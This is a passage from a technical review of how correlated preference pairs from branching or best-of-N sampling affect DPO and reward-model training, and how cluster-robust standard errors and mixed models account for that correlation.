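The push on each response depends on which pairs are used. One baseline in Liao and colleagues' study pairs each response only with the next one in the ranking. Every response except the first and last is then chosen once and rejected once, so its pushes cancel at the start of training and only the first and last responses are affected. If an automatic check instead finds seven responses right and one wrong, and each right response is paired with the wrong one, the wrong one gets a push of −7 and each right one gets +1.

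When samples branch, the pushes on the completions also add up on the text they share. Suppose the completions of one first half rank first, second, third and fifth. The push on that first half is 7 + 5 + 3 − 1 = 14, twice the push on the second half of the best response. The other first half gets −14. These totals come from the 16 pairs that compare completions of different first halves, of which completions of the better first half win 15 and lose one. The 12 sibling pairs have no direct effect on the first halves, because the shared prefix cancels. A dataset with both kinds of pair can therefore change the model's first halves more than any single second half.

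### Choosing the best of N

Many developers widen margins deliberately by generating N responses to a prompt and using the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response can be the worst of the N or a random one from the rest. Pukdee and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from such data. Their cleanest result is for a simplified version in which the rejected response is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. With unlimited data, the learned margin between two responses y and y′ is

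N log( F(y) / F(y′) ) + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

If each response is rare, the formula simplifies to (N − 1) log( F(y) / F(y′) ). The table gives its value for a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median.

| N | Learned margin | Implied chance that the better response is the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 99.99% |

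The two responses are the same in every row. Their margin grows fifteenfold only because of how the developer selected the training pairs.

In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N responses as the chosen one, so the judge always ranks the chosen response higher. The training loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, and nothing in the data limits them. Their final size depends on limits built into the reward model, and presumably also on how long the developer trains it.

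Selecting the best response also leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses as N grows, because the chosen responses all come from the very top of the range. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity. In a graph with responses as points and comparisons as lines, the data approach a star, with the best response at the centre and hardly any lines among the others. If the rejected response is the worst of N, the graph approaches a single line from best to worst. Such data provide little information about how to order two middling responses, even though the margins are wide.

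In an experiment with artificial data, larger N gave more accurate reward models when there were few pairs, but N = 2 was at least as good with 8,192 or more pairs. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. This reversal didn't appear with real prompts from UltraFeedback, where larger N helped at first and then made little difference. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The N = 16 dataset needs a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384), so the better choice depends on whether labels or responses cost more.

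This theory assumes a judge that always identifies the best response. With a noisy judge, picking the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses also exaggerates the difference between them. If eight responses are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will exceed the lowest by 2.85 on average. The theory also assumes that the N responses are drawn independently. With branching samples, the best and worst of eight are more likely than a random pair to have different first halves, so selecting them also reduces how much text the pair shares.

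### Scores that share rollouts

Some tree methods score partial answers as well as finished ones, and the errors in these scores are correlated. In *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the value of a partial answer is the average value of its continuations, and training compares each branch with its siblings. *LEAF* (2026) samples complete responses without deliberate branching, finds openings that several responses share, and estimates each opening's value from the rewards of the responses that begin with it.

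*d-TreeRPO* (2025) uses trees with four branches of four completions each. Suppose training scores every branch and completion by its value minus its parent's, which gives 20 scores from only 16 rewards. If an automatic check wrongly gives one failed completion a reward of 1 instead of 0, the value of its branch rises by 1/4 and the value of the whole tree by 1/16. That completion's score is then 3/4 too high, and its three siblings' scores are each 1/4 too low. The branch's own score is 3/16 too high, and the other three branches' scores are each 1/16 too low. The mistake therefore changes eight of the 20 scores and may affect any preference pair built from one of them.

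The extra scores can still be useful. With the same 16 completions, *d-TreeRPO* did better when it scored individual steps than when it gave every token the final reward, especially on puzzles. This gain comes from making better use of the 16 rewards, and the extra scores add no independent observations.

### Average margins and quality

Papers sometimes report a larger average margin as evidence for a method. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports an average of 0.74 for its method and 0.54 for DPO on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. It also reports that its method orders more of the pairs correctly, which is better evidence because doubling every implicit reward would double the average margin without changing the order of any two responses. Margins of 5, −1, −1 and −1 also have the same average as four margins of 0.5, even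 though three of the four pairs are in the wrong order.

A model can produce a large margin even when there is no real difference between the two responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested DPO models on pairs of translations that were equally good by construction. Ideally the margins would have been close to zero, but their standard deviation was about 9, compared with about 12 for pairs with a clear winner. The models gave one of the two tied translations a probability close to 1 of being better.

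Fodeh and colleagues show that the margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and that of the rejected response by 15. The margin is then 1, which counts as a success by this measure, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response.

A wider gap in quality between the two training responses does not reliably produce a better model either. Liao and colleagues found that DPO worked best when the rejected responses were moderately bad, and worse when they were very bad or nearly as good as the chosen ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, note that earlier studies disagree about whether larger gaps help. In their own experiments, better chosen responses improved results even when the gap stayed the same, while changing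 the quality of the rejected responses made little difference.

The average margin is still useful for following one model through training. If β and the held-out pairs stay fixed, and the pairs come from prompts outside the training set, a rising average shows that the model is moving toward the labeled preferences. For sibling pairs, though, the average doesn't measure how well the model writes the first halves of responses.

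## Cluster-robust standard errors and mixed models

Any figure computed from branching samples, such as an average margin or a win rate, needs a standard error that allows for the correlation between pairs from the same prompt. For a simple average, researchers can use the design effect to calculate one if they know the correlation. For harder questions, such as how much a judge favours length after allowing for formatting, the standard tools are cluster-robust standard errors, which correct only the estimate's uncertainty, and mixed models, which represent the sources of the correlation explicitly and usually change the estimate too.

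Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the judge favours length, and the longer response wins 50.8% of the 28,000 pairs in the running example. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.30 percentage points, and the result would be 2.7 standard errors above 50% (z = 2.7). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.4, the standard error rises to 0.76 points and z falls to 1.1. Chance alone would then produce a gap that large about 29% of the time.

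### The sandwich estimator

The calculation starts from a logistic preference model, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward written as a weighted sum of measured features:

P(i beats j) = σ( β · (xᵢ − xⱼ) ).

Here xᵢ lists the features of response i, and β contains their weights. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a model of this kind for votes in Compar:IA, a French arena where people choose between two language models' answers. It includes a term for each language model and the differences in presentation between the two answers, so it can estimate how strongly formatting or length is associated with winning.

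The question about length needs only one feature. If the researcher lists the longer response first in every pair and sets the feature difference to 1, β is the log-odds that the longer response wins. Computing the cluster-robust standard error then takes five steps.

1. Fit the model as if all the pairs were independent. The estimate is log(0.508/0.492) = 0.032.
2. Multiply each pair's residual by its feature difference to get its score contribution, and add up the contributions within each prompt. The residual is 0.492 if the longer response won and −0.508 if it lost. The model expects the longer response to win 14.2 of a prompt's 28 pairs, so a prompt where it wins 20 has a total of 5.8, and one where it wins nine has a total of −5.2.
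3. Square each prompt's total and add up the squares to get B. With several features, each total is a vector s, and the outer product s sᵀ replaces the square.
4. Calculate the information matrix A, which is the sum over pairs of p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature difference. Here it is 28,000 × 0.508 × 0.492, or about 7,000.
5. Put B between two copies of the inverse of A, which gives the method its nickname, the sandwich: V = A⁻¹ B A⁻¹. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal of V.

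If the pairs were independent, a prompt's total would have a variance of 7.0. B would be about 7,000, the same as A, and V would reduce to 1/A, the ordinary variance. The standard error of β would be 0.012. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance of a prompt's total is 6.4 times as large, or 44.8, so B is about 44,800 and the standard error is 0.030. Dividing 0.032 by 0.030 gives z = 1.1 again. The researcher didn't have to know or estimate the correlation, because the square of a prompt's total includes both the 28 squared residuals and every product of two different residuals, and those products reflect the covariances.

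The correction doesn't change the estimate, because the first step sets it and the later steps only use it. *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Logistic Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024) calls the quantity maximised in the first step a pseudo-loglikelihood, because it is computed as if the observations were independent when they aren't. After the correction, the longer response still wins 50.8% of the pairs, but the researcher is less sure that it would win more than half on new prompts.

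Some labels would be correlated even if the judge were indifferent to length on every prompt. Suppose the judge ranks a prompt's eight responses in an order unrelated to their lengths. That ranking determines all 28 labels, and the number of pairs won by the longer response has a variance of 16.3, compared with 7 for 28 coin flips. The design effect is 2.3 and z falls to 1.8, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold even without differences between prompts. The sandwich estimator accounts for this correlation automatically, because pairs that share a response also share a prompt.

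The sandwich estimator also doesn't depend on which response the researcher lists first, whereas the correlation between raw outcomes does. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both the residual and the feature difference, so their product stays the same. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation with 100 clusters in which the within-cluster correlation was only 0.001 for both the residuals and the explanatory variable, but 0.5 for their product. The clustered standard error was 25 times as large as the unclustered one, even though someone who checked only the residuals would have expected no difference.

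### Choosing the level of clustering

Clustering by prompt also accounts for shared prefixes, because it allows any correlation between two of a prompt's 28 pairs, whether they share a response, a first half or only the prompt. Clustering by first half would ignore the correlation between pairs from a prompt's two different first halves. It also couldn't assign the 16 pairs that compare completions of different first halves to a single cluster, because each of those pairs belongs to both.

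Cluster-robust standard errors require clusters to be independent of one another. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, calls this assumption crucial because, without it, the usual corrections are invalid however large the sample is. If someone wrote the 1,000 prompts by filling in 40 templates, prompts from the same template may resemble each other, and clustering by prompt would not account for that.

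A common response is to cluster at the highest level that leaves enough clusters. Abadie and colleagues disagree. They argue that the level should follow from how the researcher obtained the data, and they give two reasons to cluster:

- The researcher sampled some clusters from a larger population, and the claim covers the clusters left out.
- The researcher assigned a treatment to whole clusters instead of to individual units.

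Their simulation met neither condition. The sample included all 100 clusters in the population, and each unit had its own random assignment. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, which is why the clustered standard error was so large. But the unclustered one was right, since a new sample would have included the same 100 clusters.

By this rule, a claim about new prompts requires clustering by prompt, and a claim about prompts from new templates requires clustering by template. The researcher has to decide whether to cluster based on the design and the claim, because the data can show only whether clustering would change the standard error.

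*RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often language models refuse biological research prompts and tests whether refusals depend on the company that made the model. It clusters by prompt, which is reasonable for a claim about these particular models. But all of a model's answers come from the same company, so a claim about the company's models in general would also require clustering by model, and there are far fewer models than prompts.

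### When there are few clusters

Fitting the model makes the residuals sum to zero, so if all the data came from one prompt, that prompt's total would be zero and the sandwich standard error would be too. With only a handful of clusters, the fitted estimate is still pulled toward each cluster's data, which makes the cluster totals and the standard error too small.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, rates 21 judges with a Bradley-Terry model. Each match is between a judge and a pair of conversations, and the judge wins by correctly identifying the flaw in the worse conversation. The standard errors are clustered by conversation pair, because many judges can get the same ambiguous pair wrong. This works for the judges' ratings, since each judge faces hundreds of pairs. But *RankJudge* also gives each conversation pair a difficulty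 rating with its own interval. The residuals for one pair add up to zero across judges, so the pair's own cluster contributes almost nothing to the estimated variance of its rating, and the interval is probably much too narrow.

The simplest of several corrections multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and makes a smaller adjustment for the number of coefficients. Researchers then compare the test statistic with a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. With 1,000 prompts as clusters, the threshold for significance at the 5% level stays at 1.96, but with seven annotators it rises to 2.45. The package *LOGITJACK*, by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, makes this change for logistic models because Stata's default bases the degrees of freedom on the number of observations and usually produces too many significant results.

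A better correction is the cluster jackknife, which refits the model G times, leaving out one cluster each time. Writing β̂₍g₎ for the estimate without cluster g,

V = ((G − 1)/G) Σ (β̂₍g₎ − β̂)².

The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time, so the estimate cannot adapt to the omitted cluster. MacKinnon reports that in simulations with linear models, the jackknife almost always gave more reliable tests than the standard sandwich, and sees no case where the standard version is preferable. For logistic models, MacKinnon and colleagues found that the standard version can be very unreliable, and they derived an approximation to the jackknife that avoids refitting the model for each omitted cluster.

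There is no fixed threshold for having too few clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier advice as a minimum of about 50, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. But *Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2022) warns that the problem can occur even with many clusters. This can happen when a few large clusters dominate the estimate. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) found that better methods helped most when clusters were few or varied a lot in size. Preference datasets usually have thousands of prompts, so having too few clusters is more often a problem when clustering by annotator.

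### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by resampling the data, as Noonan did with whole questions. In the running example, a researcher would resample whole prompts, refit the model each time, and use the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error. Resampling individual pairs would treat pairs from the same prompt as independent and reproduce the misleading standard error of 0.30 points.

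This version should work well when every prompt has 28 pairs. MacKinnon notes that it often performs less well when clusters differ in size, because the number of observations changes from one resample to the next. The wild cluster bootstrap avoids this by keeping every cluster. It multiplies each cluster's score total by 1 or −1 at random and recalculates the t-statistic. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the recalculated t-statistic is further from zero than the original.

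### Crossed clusters

Labels can be correlated because they concern the same prompt and also because they come from the same annotator. Neither grouping contains the other, since one annotator labels many prompts and one prompt may have many annotators. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, treat such cases under the name of multiway clustering. The variance is

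V = V(by prompt) + V(by annotator) − V(by prompt and annotator together).

The last term corrects for counting twice the labels that share both a prompt and an annotator.

Suppose 28 annotators each label one pair from every prompt in the running example. If pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2 and labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.01, the three terms are 6.4, 11.0 and 1 times the naive variance. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 16.4, so the standard error is 1.21 points and z is 0.7. The smaller correlation adds more variance because each annotator gives 1,000 labels, while each prompt receives only 28. Slight differences in how much annotators like long answers can therefore add more variance than everything the pairs from one prompt have in common.

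*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows the effect in real data. Seven readers compared pairs of short stories, one by a model trained to reason and one by a model without that training. GPT-5 won 60.0% of the 140 overall judgments in one of its matchups with GPT-4o. Treating the judgments as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%. When the researchers resampled the story pairs, GPT-5 won more than half of the judgments in 99.9% of resamples. A mixed model that also allowed for differences between readers gave an interval of 43% to 78%.

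The study contains 18 such comparisons, one for each combination of matchup and story aspect. Ten were significant when the researchers resampled story pairs, and five when they resampled readers. The count was also five with the mixed model. Because there were only seven readers, even those five results are less certain than their intervals suggest.

### A mixed logistic model

A mixed model adds a term for each prompt, first half and annotator, and treats the terms of each kind as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. These terms are called random effects, and the researcher estimates their variances along with the coefficients. For the running example, let annotator a's score for response i be

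score = A_g + U_h + Wᵢ + V_a + (β + b_g + d_a) xᵢ.

A_g is the effect of the prompt, U_h that of the first half and Wᵢ that of the rest of the response. V_a is the annotator's general leniency. The last term is the effect of length xᵢ. The strength of this effect is β on average, but differs from β by b_g for this prompt and by d_a for this annotator. Each first half belongs to one prompt, so first halves are nested in prompts, while annotators are crossed with prompts.

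Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so the model for a pair uses the difference between two scores:

log-odds(i beats j) = (β + b_g + d_a)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (U_h(i) − U_h(j)) + (Wᵢ − Wⱼ).

As with blocking, the prompt effect A_g cancels, and so do the first-half effects if the two responses are siblings. The annotator's leniency V_a cancels too. A_g, U_h, Wᵢ and V_a are random intercepts, which raise or lower a score by a fixed amount. A_g and V_a cancel from every comparison, so they can't explain any correlation between comparisons.

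The random slopes b_g and d_a don't cancel. If long answers suit some prompts better than others, b_g shifts all of a prompt's pairs in the same direction. Leaving b_g out of the model would mean treating those pairs as separate evidence about β, which would make the standard error too small. Blocking didn't remove this variation in the earlier example, where a lower sampling temperature helped some prompts more than others.

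A researcher can easily leave the slopes out by accident when fitting a logistic model to the labels with a random intercept for each prompt. If the two responses appear in random order, that intercept only measures whether the first-listed response tends to win on that prompt. It should be close to zero, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that clustering doesn't matter. If the longer response always comes first and its feature difference is 1, the intercept is b_g, the slope that the model needs. The story study used this second setup. Its outcome was whether the reader chose the story by the reasoning model, so its random intercepts for readers measure how much readers differ in their taste for such stories.

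### Variance shares and shrinkage

The estimated variances show where more data would help. In the story study, the variance between readers exceeded the variance between story pairs in 12 of the 18 comparisons, so recruiting more readers would usually have improved precision more than adding stories. But in six of the 18, the estimated variance between story pairs was exactly zero. With 20 pairs per matchup, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the pairs really had the same effect.

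Prompts' share of the total variance depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the randomness of a single yes-or-no choice has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. If b_g has a variance of 1.23, prompts account for 1.23/(1.23 + 3.29), or 27% of the variance between labels on that scale. The correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes is only 0.20, and this is the figure to use in the design effect.

*RefusalBench* reports a variance between prompts of 0.405 on the log-odds scale, which would be 11% of the total by the same calculation. It also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.022 and cites this low figure as confirmation that clustered standard errors are more suitable than a mixed model. The size of the correlation doesn't determine which method is more suitable. Clustering also still matters at this low value, since 100 answers per prompt would give a design effect of 3.2.

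A mixed model can also estimate the effect for each individual prompt, and it pulls these estimates toward the overall average. This is called shrinkage. In the simpler linear version of the model, the estimate for a prompt with m pairs keeps a fraction

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

of its observed distance from the average. Suppose the longer response wins three quarters of the pairs for each of two prompts, one with 28 pairs and the other with four. At ρ = 0.2, the first prompt keeps 88% of its distance from 50.8%, giving an estimate of 72%. The second keeps half, giving 63%. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, because an extreme result from four pairs is often luck, but it can hide a prompt that really is unusual.

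### Why the coefficients differ

The β in a mixed model describes a typical prompt and annotator, with all the random effects at zero, while the β in an ordinary logistic model describes the population average. These differ because the logistic curve isn't straight. Suppose the longer response has log-odds of winning of 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, so it wins 50% and 88% of the time. The average log-odds is 1, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%, but the average win rate is 69%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.80.

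In the running example, if the correlation of 0.2 comes entirely from differences in b_g, the mixed model's coefficient is about 0.040, compared with 0.032 from the ordinary fit. Both fits use the same data, and the larger coefficient does not mean that length matters more. Predicting the share of all pairs that longer responses will win requires either the ordinary fit's coefficient or the mixed model's predictions averaged over prompts.

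| | Cluster-robust standard error | Mixed logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Clusters are independent | The random effects are the right ones and have roughly normal distributions |
| Correlation within a prompt | Any pattern | Only patterns that the random effects can produce |
| Coefficient | Population average | Typical prompt and annotator |
| Other output | None | Variance from each source, estimates for individual prompts and annotators |
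| Common failure | Too few clusters, or a few that dominate | Missing random slopes, or variances estimated as zero |

The cluster-robust standard error is the safer tool for testing whether longer responses win more than half the time on new prompts. It makes fewer assumptions, and 1,000 prompts are plenty of clusters. A researcher deciding whether to pay for more prompts or more annotators needs the mixed model.

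### Errors that neither method corrects

Both methods describe how much an estimate would vary over repeated samples, so neither can detect an error that would recur in all of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that human annotators could introduce such an error, because people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer more comforting responses. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators in this state, and they are more likely by δ to choose a certain kind of response, the average probability of choosing it rises by fδ.

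In one of their illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 points, so a response that would win 50% of the time wins 53%. With 1,000 independent annotators, the standard error would be 1.6 points. If the annotators work in groups of 200 with a within-group correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 48 and the standard error is 7.2 points. The second standard error is more accurate, but both intervals are centred on 53%. Recruiting more annotators who work under the same conditions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A mixed model wouldn't help either, because its annotator effects have a mean of zero, so any shift that annotators share on average becomes part of β.

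Training can enlarge this shift. Moving from 50% to 53% raises the reward margin by 0.12. If reinforcement learning fully optimises a language model with a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the favoured response are multiplied by e^1.2, or about 3.3, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper presents the mechanism as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence that annotators are under strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has directly measured the correlation between annotators who label preferences. The arithmetic still applies to any habit that annotators share. In the running example, if a fifth of the labels shifted by four points toward longer responses, that would produce the entire 0.8-point excess.

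Correlated errors can also bias an estimate when a model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They then used a standard method that estimates a judge's error rate without true labels by assuming that repeated judgments are independent given the true label. Under that assumption, a judge that makes the same mistake ten times appears reliable, and the method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Widening the intervals wouldn't have corrected this bias. Adding a parameter for the correlation brought the estimates much closer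 to the truth, at least on the balanced half, where 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true rate 90% of the time.

As with the prefixes from 500 questions, neither method determines whether pairs or prompts should count equally when cluster size is related to the outcome. Suppose half the prompts have seven usable pairs each, and a reward model gets 90% of them right, while the other half have 16 each, and it gets 60% right. Its accuracy is 69% if every pair counts equally and 75% if every prompt does. A linear mixed model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.2 gives a third answer, about 73%, because it gives prompts with more pairs more weight, but less than proportionally more. A cluster-robust standard error would correctly describe the uncertainty of the 69%.

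### Correlations that pairs can't reveal

Some facts about preferences can't be recovered from pairwise choices. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each person assigns rewards to n responses, and these rewards have a joint normal distribution across people. The rewards for two responses are correlated if people who like one also tend to like the other. This correlation in taste is separate from the correlation between labels that a cluster-robust standard error allows for.

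They prove that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. This is plausible because three responses give only three pairwise probabilities, but fixing the arbitrary zero and scale of the rewards still leaves four unknowns, two averages and two quantities describing the spread and correlations. In the clearest case, all the responses have the same average reward, so every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are.

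Asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal correlations that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a prompt has two sibling responses and one unrelated response, all equally popular. If people's ratings of the three are independent and equally variable, each response is the favourite of a third of people. If everyone rates the two siblings almost identically, the unrelated response is the favourite of about half and each sibling of about a quarter. The pairwise results are 50-50 in both cases. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of best-of-three choices uniquely determine the averages and correlations for any number of responses.

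If a mixed model fitted to unlinked pairwise choices produces such correlations, they must therefore come from the model's assumptions. A complete ranking by one person contains the missing information, because it reveals that person's favourite in every set of three responses. If a developer splits the ranking into pairs and doesn't record which ranking each pair came from, no later analysis of the pairs can recover that information.

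## What correlated pairs do to training and validation

Researchers use standard errors and mixed models to work out how much they can conclude from a set of pairs. A developer who trains a model on the same pairs mostly wants to know whether more of them would improve it, and an effective sample size doesn't determine that. At a correlation of 0.2, the 28 pairs from one prompt count as 4.4 independent pairs for estimating an average, but deleting 23 of them might still make the trained model worse.

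The design effect has a counterpart in training. Each training step follows the gradient, which is an average over pairs, and this average varies more from sample to sample if the pairs from one prompt all push the model the same way. But the correlation can differ for each of the network's millions or billions of parameters. Two pairs from the pencil problem might both affect how the model multiplies, while only one affects how it lays out the answer. The gradient also changes as the model learns. No single number converts 28,000 correlated pairs into an equivalent number of useful training examples, so developers have to find out by experiment how much the pairs help.

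### Overfitting in a single pass

The best-known evidence that correlated pairs can harm training comes from the 2022 InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking of four to nine responses into all its pairwise comparisons. When they shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data. They then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element, so the model learned from them together in one update. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on validation data.

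If a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling spreads these over the whole training pass, so the model trains on the same response up to eight times instead of the usual once. By the later comparisons, it may have memorised that this response usually wins. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model tended to overfit if it was trained on the data for more than one pass, and repetition within a pass had the same effect.

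Their remedy also saved computation. The model scores each of the nine responses once, whereas 36 separate comparisons would require scoring 72.

Besides the timing, the remedy changed the weight of each prompt and the number of updates. The new loss divides the total for each prompt by its number of comparisons, so a prompt with 36 comparisons has the same weight as one with six, instead of six times the weight as in the shuffled dataset. If each batch holds as many prompts as it previously held comparisons, one pass over the data makes between a sixth and a thirty-sixth as many updates. We can't tell from this result how much of the overfitting came from repeated responses and how much from the larger number of updates.

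Repeating whole pairs can do similar damage. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models, tested a length-normalised variant of DPO on UltraFeedback. One pass raised the average benchmark score from 55.7 to 57.3, but three passes with otherwise identical settings lowered it to 53.4. The institute trained the final models for one pass.

Some developers now avoid repeated prompts almost entirely. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that only about 6,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 preference data were duplicates, and removing them left 264,806 pairs, each with a unique prompt. The duplicates were removed because the new dataset took every chosen response from the same model, so a repeated prompt would have added little. Pan and colleagues also used only unique prompts in their DPO experiments.

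### More pairs from the same prompts

*Tulu 3* also contains the most direct test of whether extra pairs help. Adding unique prompts improved DPO results, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 on the same prompts brought no significant gain. Each prompt has four responses, and the largest version contained nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt. The first pair uses two of the responses, so the other five add only two new ones.

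Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran a much smaller test of the same idea. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The chosen response was Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected one came from the model. One dataset had 65 pairs from 65 sonnets. The other kept five rejected continuations for each of the same sonnets, which gave 325 pairs.

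With 65 pairs, DPO raised the score by 0.28 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The score measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original. With 325 pairs, no checkpoint beat the model as it was before DPO. Feng and Yang conclude that the extra pairs over-reinforced a narrow set of prompts and made training unstable.

That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The score comes from 12 sonnets, and its standard deviation across repeated generations from one model was also 0.28. If each reported score is a single evaluation, picking the best of eight checkpoints would produce an apparent gain of about 0.4 points even if DPO did nothing. The amount of training per pass also differs, since one pass over 325 pairs takes as many updates as five passes over 65. The smaller dataset gave its best score after four passes, so the model trained on 325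 pairs may have peaked and declined before its first checkpoint.

Sampling new responses differs from forming more pairs from existing ones. Kim and colleagues compared tree search with independent sampling, and they also varied the number of independent responses per prompt from 4 to 64. They used prompts with five constraints and kept pairs in which the chosen response satisfied four constraints and the rejected one satisfied one or two. No response appeared in more than one pair. The trained models improved as the number of responses rose to about 32, then levelled off or got slightly worse.

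The number of constraints satisfied was fixed, so the improvement can't have come from chosen responses that satisfied more of them. It may have come from covering more prompts, because four responses often include no pair with exactly the required scores, and a prompt without such a pair drops out of the dataset. The figure of 32 is therefore a rough guide to how many responses to generate for this kind of filter, not a measure of how many correlated pairs a model can learn from.

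### Prompts or responses under a fixed budget

A developer who can afford 8,000 responses could spread them over 8,000 prompts or generate eight for each of 1,000. Statistical theory favours more prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the reinforcement-learning stage. For a given model, they bound the gap between its average reward (less the penalty for drift) on n sampled prompts, with K responses each, and its true average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

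(1 + 2βτ) [ √( log(4/δ) / 2n ) + √( log(4/δ) / 2nK ) ],

where β is the weight of the penalty and τ is the limit at which training clips the log ratio. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses each, generating unlimited further responses would lower the bound by 26%. Spreading the original 8,000 responses over 8,000 prompts would lower it by 48%.

If every response takes the same amount of compute, the recommendation is to use the compute budget for more prompts. If the model has to process a long prompt before it can respond, the balance shifts toward more responses per prompt. The bound assumes that the K responses are independent once the prompt is fixed, which isn't true of branching samples. It is also only an upper limit on the gap, and the actual gap depends on how much prompts differ.

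An experiment on fine-tuning found the opposite. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, kept the total number of responses fixed and varied the number per prompt. They used a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with two responses per prompt, and added up to two more from other language models. They trained two models in two ways, with supervised training that imitates only the top-ranked response and with a ranking loss that learns from the order of all the responses. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers.

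| Training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 each | 12,000 prompts, 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, ranking loss | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, supervised | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, ranking loss | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, supervised | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Song and colleagues found that halving the prompts and doubling the responses raised the score in all eight comparisons, by between 1.25 and 2.43 points. These comparisons include a repeat of the experiment with an eighth of the data.

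Most of this gain probably doesn't come from comparing responses. Supervised training uses only the best response to each prompt, so it had half as many examples with four responses per prompt as with two. It still gained 1.7 points on average, nearly as much as the 2.0 points for the ranking loss. Song and colleagues suggest that the supervised results improved because the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. This also fits with what Pan and colleagues found, that the quality of the chosen response has the largest influence on DPO.

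Other features of the experiment may have favoured more responses per prompt. A reward model ranked the responses, and a larger reward model from the same project scored the results. Every run lasted 4,000 steps, so the models went through the smaller sets of prompts more times. The budget was also a fixed number of responses, not comparisons. Four responses to each of 12,000 prompts give 72,000 comparisons, three times as many as two responses to each of 24,000. A developer who pays people for every comparison would face a different trade-off.

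These results are compatible with the lack of improvement in *Tulu 3*, because sampling another response can produce a better one to learn from, while forming another pair reuses the same four responses.

### Weights, single pairs and graph losses

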